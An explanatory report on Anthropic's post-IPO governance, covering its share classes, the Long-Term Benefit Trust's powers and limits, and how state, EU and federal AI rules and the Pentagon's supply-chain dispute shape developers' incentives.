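| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share on general matters, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
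| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters are the questions a company ordinarily puts to its shareholders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the founders' 50.1 per cent to the trust's majority of directors, because they belong to different votes. But the founders and the trustees can together choose the whole board. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote.

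Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that it ends only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly a tenth of Anthropic between them. If they keep their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their stock, they will own about 2 per cent of the company and still control 50.1 per cent of the general votes.

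The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote. Otherwise, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If the founders were deadlocked over a proposal that Class A holders supported by 60 to 40, Class F would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass with 60 per cent of all votes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give public investors a say that they normally lack.

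Chief executive Dario Amodei has some extra votes because two agreements let him vote Anthropic shares owned by charities, which cannot revoke the agreements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). These votes matter little while the founders agree, but they would matter if Class F had to follow the Class A result.

### Replacing the chief executive

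The trustees are strongest when they want a new chief executive, because the board appoints the chief executive and they can elect four of its seven directors. If one of the four refused to dismiss Amodei, the trustees could replace that director and try again. The founders could normally choose only the other three directors, so they would lose the vote by four to three.

But the trust's directors hold a majority only when all its seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trustees had not replaced Jay Kreps, who had left the board in May. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), and a representative of investors. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

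So for more than four months, Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on whether to release a model, although he presumably could not have used that power to keep his own job. In the prospectus, the company promises the trust a majority of the board's "authorized members", a number that includes empty seats. The trustees could solve this by appointing someone. A careful search takes time, but it is a poor sign that they left their deciding seat empty while the company prepared for its listing.

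Dismissing Amodei would also only start the dispute. He would remain a director, since the founders elect him, and other founders hold senior jobs in the company. If most of the researchers threatened to leave with him, the trustees could face the same choice as OpenAI's board in 2023. The founders, for their part, could not replace Amodei without the vote of at least one director chosen by the trust.

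### Selling the company

A sale would need much broader agreement. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The trustees could stop a merger by removing directors who supported it, and the founders could vote it down with their 50.1 per cent.

Public investors have the least influence, even if a bidder offers them far more than the market price. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9 per cent of the general votes but could not elect any directors while the founders were united. If the founders were deadlocked, the bidder could elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the other four. Delaware's first ruling on public benefit corporations also lets directors who sell control consider more than the best price, which helps the board resist a high offer.

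Before the listing, the charter also required Anthropic to warn the trustees about certain deals. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* interprets one version as giving the trust five days' notice before anyone transferred stock with at least half of the voting power, and favours a threshold of 2 per cent. According to loops, Anthropic also had to tell the trustees before transferring a sufficiently capable model. This is a sensible addition because a developer could sell its most valuable and dangerous asset without selling any shares.

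Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, went further, describing the trust as able to block important decisions. A right to notice does not block anything by itself, but it is useful to the trustees because they can replace directors before a deal goes through.

### Changing or ending the trust

The third dispute matters most, because anyone who can end the trust can also undo what the trustees win in the other two. Anthropic expected to make most changes with the trustees' consent, but it also created what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without that consent.

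*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees whenever they disagreed. The charter seemed to show the opposite, because Anthropic could not take away the powers of the trust's Class T stock without the trust's consent. Both readings can be right, because the charter protects the stock, while a separate agreement governs the trust that owns it. Stockholders could therefore leave Class T untouched and still change the trust.

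The lawyers who helped design the trust defended the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic learned from experience and its technology became more powerful. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it makes the trust easiest to undo in its early years, when investors have learned least about how it will operate.

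The terms stayed private until the listing, when Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus.

The founders' new share affects the vote calculation for any override in which it is counted. The table uses three illustrative thresholds and assumes that Class F has its usual 50.1 per cent of the votes.

| Share of all votes needed to override the trust | Class A votes the founders would have to win | Could Class A holders succeed without the founders? |
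|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | No |
| 75% | 50% | No |
| 85% | 70% | No |

At 75 per cent, for instance, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, which is half of the 49.9 points that Class A holders have. The founders' own Class A shares would supply some of those points. Outside investors could not reach any of the three thresholds without the founders.

Employees may matter more than outside investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust and will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The limited matters on which Class E votes therefore probably include changes to the trust. If he is right, the trustees can outvote the founders on the board only as long as the staff do not side with the founders.

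This rule prevents the founders from removing their overseers alone, and employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help them. But only current staff can vote, and Rijo reports that an employee who goes to work for a rival loses that right, so a researcher who resigned in protest and joined a competitor could not vote to defend the trust.

The trust should become stronger as the founders leave. Once Class F ends, the trustees will still choose most of the directors, and no other group will have a permanent majority of the general votes. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says investors will also find it harder to change the rest of the board, because directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone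 with no commitment to the mission gets hold of Class T. Directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit.

### What the trustees have done

The trustees' main known work has been choosing people. The trustee-appointed directors at the time of the prospectus were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

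These are experienced executives who could recognise a badly run company, but none is known for research on AI safety. The same is true of the trustees, and Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remains from the original five. The other current trustees are a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

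Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but according to the prospectus they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their say over some of the company's risk reports could be an important check. No public record shows the trust using this or any other power to stop something the founders wanted. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, the trustees did not object publicly.

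One departure raises a question about the trustees' independence. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, was well qualified, and there is no evidence that the prospect of the job influenced any decision. But a trustee who hopes for a senior position has a reason to avoid offending the founders, even without owning shares. Anthropic could reduce this problem by making trustees wait a few years before joining the company.

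The founders also have a role in choosing directors that founders of most listed companies don't have. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees can still elect whom they like, but a company executive will help oversee the search for directors who are meant to supervise management.

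### Whether staff and suppliers will pull it towards profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) warns that taking votes away from shareholders does not remove the pressure for profit. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for people and companies that have both a financial interest in an AI developer and something the developer badly needs. The main ones are employees paid in shares and the large technology firms that supply computers. They can push the company towards profit even when ordinary shareholders cannot.

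A hypothetical employee with $5 million of Anthropic shares would lose $500,000 if delaying a model lowered the share price by 10 per cent. The delay might prevent a disaster, but most of that benefit would go to other people. The employee could resist the delay without a vote by threatening to leave, since a rival would readily hire them.

Anthropic's suppliers have a different kind of influence because they help finance it. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock, but Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. Anthropic adds the interest, normally 9 per cent a year, to the debt. On the full $42 billion, that would be almost $4 billion in the first year.

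Trustees who favoured a long pause would have to consider what would happen if Anthropic missed Google's targets. For now they could probably accept losing the $30 billion, since it is only about a seventh of the cash the company has after its listing. They would have much less freedom if Anthropic had spent most of that cash on data centres and needed its suppliers to lend more.

Employees may be less interested in profit than the law review suggests. Many have pledged some of their stock to charity, and people who chose Anthropic for its caution may dislike a careless decision more than a lower share price. But Class E seems to give them a formal vote in addition to the power to leave. If Mowshowitz is right about what it covers, the structure strengthens one of the two groups the law review identified as most likely to weaken a mission. Whether that protects the mission depends on who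 works at Anthropic at the time of a vote, and the company has been hiring quickly.

### Whether the trustees have too much power

Fried and Reiter (2026) have nearly the opposite worry in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They think guardians who choose their own successors and own no shares can destroy a great deal of value, because investors cannot remove them and the guardians do not bear the cost of their mistakes.

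The paper's title comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold investments in Unilever in response, so Unilever's shareholders faced the consequences of a decision by a brand whose independent board they had not elected. In 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling the ice cream there, and the independent board sued Unilever.

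The Ben & Jerry's case shows that guardians can cost a company money, but it does not show that they were wrong to do so. The board existed to put a social mission ahead of sales in some situations, and an AI company's guardians would have to do the same to stop a dangerous release. A more serious concern for AI is that guardians may lose the company money and also reduce safety, as OpenAI's board might have done in 2023.

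Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Trustees who know this have a reason to avoid decisions that nearly all investors would consider senseless. If the threshold is high enough, they can still make decisions that leave investors worse off, as long as only some investors resent them.

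The prospectus, published several months later, weakens this argument. If Class F counts in the vote, investors can no longer end the trust without the founders. The founders have a large financial stake, so they would probably object if the trustees were ruining the company. But investors could not override the founders, whether or not the trustees sided with them, and could only sell their shares. In one respect OpenAI's investors now have more power, because enough of them voting together can remove a director.

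Experience with other companies gives investors some reassurance. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock. Their shares beat comparable ones by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares of single-class companies did slightly worse than comparable ones. Successful founders can demand more control, so control may not explain the difference. Those founders also usually wanted a high share price, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to care about it.

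The two criticisms apply to different situations. Trustees would probably lose if they opposed the founders and most of the staff, as suggested in the law review. If they acted with the founders, they could impose a large cost on investors, which is the danger that concerns Fried and Reiter. Anthropic's structure therefore protects the founders' idea of the mission quite well from shareholders, but it does much less to stop the founders themselves from undermining the mission.

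### What would be a real test

The trustees' power would be tested only if they and the founders disagreed about something expensive. Suppose a rival has released a better model. Anthropic's founders want to respond with a new model of their own, but the company's safety staff think it needs three more months of work. The delay would lose customers and put Google's funding at risk. The four directors chosen by the trust vote to wait, and the other three vote to release.

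If the founders accepted the delay, the trust would have shown that it can restrain them even when caution hurts the company. If they asked employees to help change the trust, the vote would show whether staff cared more about the mission or about keeping up with the rival. The trustees might also fail earlier, if the directors they had chosen sided with the founders and the trustees did nothing about it.

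Outsiders might never learn of such an argument if it ended in a private compromise. They would find out if the trust removed a director, because American securities rules require listed companies to report a director's departure within four business days. Until that happens, the best available evidence is who the trustees choose to fill their empty seats. A respected safety researcher who has publicly criticised Anthropic would be a more independent choice than another executive the founders already admire.

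## Can governments correct the incentives?

A government can bind all the developers it regulates at once and punish those that break its rules, whereas a trustee can restrain only one company, whose rivals may gain from its caution. In the earlier example, a developer gained $2 billion by releasing a model six months early. It would wait if it expected to pay more than that for skipping the tests, but the American state laws on frontier AI carry fines of only $1 million to $3 million.

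### What the current rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it was the first American safety law for frontier AI. Developers must publish a safety framework and reports on their models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and protect employees who report dangers. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

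New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party, which the other two laws do not (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). All three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Few developers would run a separate safety programme for the rest of the country, so the laws will probably have some effect nationwide.

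The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for uses. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for those such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

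The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3.

| Measure | Main duties | Highest penalty | Date |
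|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish safety practices; report incidents; protect whistleblowers; hire an independent auditor each year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
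| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks; keep records; allow human oversight | Usually the same | December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |
| White House accord | Form a safety team; hire an outside auditor; announce a plan for technical controls | None | December 31, 2026 |
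| White House accord | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim to hold a board review | None | January 31, 2027 |

### What a fine changes

Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $185 million a day. The highest state fine, $3 million, equals about 23 minutes of that revenue, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 8 minutes. A developer that gained $2 billion by breaking its own safety framework would still be $1.997 billion ahead after paying the $3 million fine. To cancel that gain, California would have to prove 2,000 violations and impose the maximum fine for each.

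The maximum European fine is much higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion is $2.04 billion, slightly more than the gain from early release. But a developer that thought it had a 50 per cent chance of escaping the fine would expect to pay only half that amount, and the Commission might not impose the maximum.

Companies have other reasons to comply. A published framework lets customers, journalists and employees compare a company's promises with its conduct. An incident report can also give an attorney general evidence for a larger case under other laws, such as the public nuisance law that California is using against OpenAI.

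A more basic weakness is that developers largely write the standards they have to meet. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the failures that can lead to a fine. A company can comply easily if its framework is lax, and it can relax a strict one as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic relaxed its framework in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

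The state laws may also miss some important models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York counts a model as "frontier" if training it took more than 10^26 operations, and California's threshold is the same. Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had ever trained a model above the threshold, but duties that apply to each frontier model might not cover the models below it. And because the heaviest duties depend on revenue, a laboratory that spent billions on training and sold nothing would avoid them.

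### What Washington can do without a new law

The accord is broader than the state laws in one respect, because the companies agreed to put technical controls on their models as well as publish documents. But it has no penalties, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. It also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer. The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In October, its task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

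Developers have reason to take such warnings seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company strengthened their security. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

An order barring a company from selling its best model affects its decisions far more than a $1 million fine. But a developer can prepare for such an order only if it knows what would trigger one. In August, the administration completed a framework for reviewing new frontier models and decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Fortune, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

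Congress could replace this mixture with a single law. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits under a uniform national standard. It would extend audits nationwide, but it could also prevent states from passing stricter laws later.

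### Who gets the gains

All these measures concern safety and disclosure. A company could obey them all, keep nearly all its income and do no research on tuberculosis. The measures also don't change the tax rules or public purchasing that economists want to use to steer research.

Ordinary taxes already redistribute some of the gains. The US federal government takes 21 per cent of a corporation's taxable profit. The illustrative Windfall Clause would not require that share until profits reached about 11 per cent of world output. However, companies can deduct past losses and much of their research spending, so a developer that reinvests its income may owe little for years. The revenue also goes to the US government, which has no duty to spend it on people in other countries.

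A public stake would give taxpayers part of a company's value even before it paid much tax. The American government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Trump has expressed interest in discussing stakes in the large AI companies, according to Puresource News. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $88 billion after its first day of trading, or roughly $260 for each American. But owning shares would also give the government a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly, which could lead it to regulate the company more leniently.

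### Money and expertise

AI companies and their investors can afford to influence the people who write the rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

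Spending money to oppose a law can be a good investment. If a company expected a law to cost it $2 billion, spending $100 million to oppose it would pay off on average if this raised the chance of defeating the law by more than 5 percentage points.

New York's law became weaker. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the highest fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million. The final law also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Lobbying may have caused these changes, but New York was also trying to match California. Illinois then passed a law with both audits and whistleblower protections, so the industry's money clearly does not decide the outcome everywhere.

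Expertise may be a harder problem. The people who best understand a frontier model usually work for its developer, and officials can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Under the accord and the Illinois law, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. A state could reduce this conflict of interest by licensing auditors and removing lenient ones. Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

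Governments also leave AI jobs unfilled. By February 2026, the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI positions, according to congressional auditors cited by the news site Bot Mutiny in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

### Rivalry with China

American laws do not bind Chinese developers, so officials fear that strict rules would let those developers take the lead. Puresource News reports that the Trump administration justifies its light regulation as a way to keep the United States competitive with China.

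This argument is much stronger against some rules than others. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a safety review delays each new generation of models by two weeks. If nothing else changed, they would lose their lead only after 13 generations. Whistleblower protections and incident reports delay development very little. A 15-year moratorium, by contrast, would use up the lead in six months, so it would need China's agreement.

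China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. These rules mainly cover political content and do little to prevent a catastrophe, but they show that the Chinese government will accept some delay in releasing products for something it cares about.

Rival powers have sometimes agreed to limits. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither government wanted to hand those decisions to a machine. A limit on AI research would require both countries to give up something they want, and inspectors would find it much harder to judge the capabilities of a secret model than to count missiles.

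### When the government wants fewer limits

Governments may also use their power over AI companies for purposes other than broad benefit. In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not give up two limits on how the military could use Claude.

The Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under terms that restricted its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, officials insisted on "all lawful uses" that September, and the company agreed to drop every restriction except those two. The dispute worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. News reports in the court record, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), describe Anthropic raising concerns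 with Palantir, a contractor, about its technology's role in the operation.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and the company refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth named it a supply-chain risk. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains, this designation lets the government exclude companies whose products could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

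#### Both sides' case

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with military operations. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and could change its behaviour before the military received it. The questions about Venezuela had also made officials doubt that the company would keep its software working. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) supports the Pentagon, saying that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses. Elected officials do have a better claim than a company's founders to decide how the armed forces operate.

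Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law on mass surveillance is out of date. It said it could not alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it on classified systems. It also accused the government of retaliating against it for its public views on AI safety. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, but it went further and restricted what other contractors could buy.

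#### Where the litigation stands

Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

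On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

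On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to do so.

#### What the dispute does to incentives

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even a loss of $300 million would be 100 times the highest state fine. An American developer in 2026 therefore risked far more by keeping a limit the Pentagon disliked than by breaking its own safety framework. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation.

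Congress could settle the underlying disagreement by passing laws on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Elected legislators would then make the decision, and a careful company would not lose contracts to a less careful rival by respecting the limits. But Congress might choose looser limits than Anthropic's.

### Whether regulation protects the leaders

Opponents of regulation argue that it entrenches large companies and delays useful products. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $5 million annual audit, for example, would take less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a startup with $10 million. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring audits only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, where the same audit would take at most 1 per cent.

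The federal review framework is more worrying for small developers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies releasing models for anyone to download were unsure whether they could submit those models for review. If they can't, customers might choose "government-approved" models from larger companies even if the unreviewed ones are equally safe. The administration could largely fix this by publishing its criteria and letting any developer apply.

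Delaying new models also has a cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the benefit of AI to American users at $172 billion a year. If a new model would raise this by 10 per cent, the 30-day review reportedly included in the federal framework would cost users about $1.4 billion. The review would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $5 trillion accident by more than about one in 3,500. The true cost is higher, because the estimate leaves out business customers and any medical advances. Reviews therefore make more sense for models that might cause a catastrophe than for every small update.

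The industry's political spending is some evidence that strict rules don't mainly serve the leading companies. If they did, the companies' executives and investors would have little reason to spend so much to prevent such rules. These companies might still welcome a weak national law that overrode stricter state ones. Whether the FRONTIER Act would restrain or protect them depends largely on how strict its audits are and whether states may pass stricter laws.
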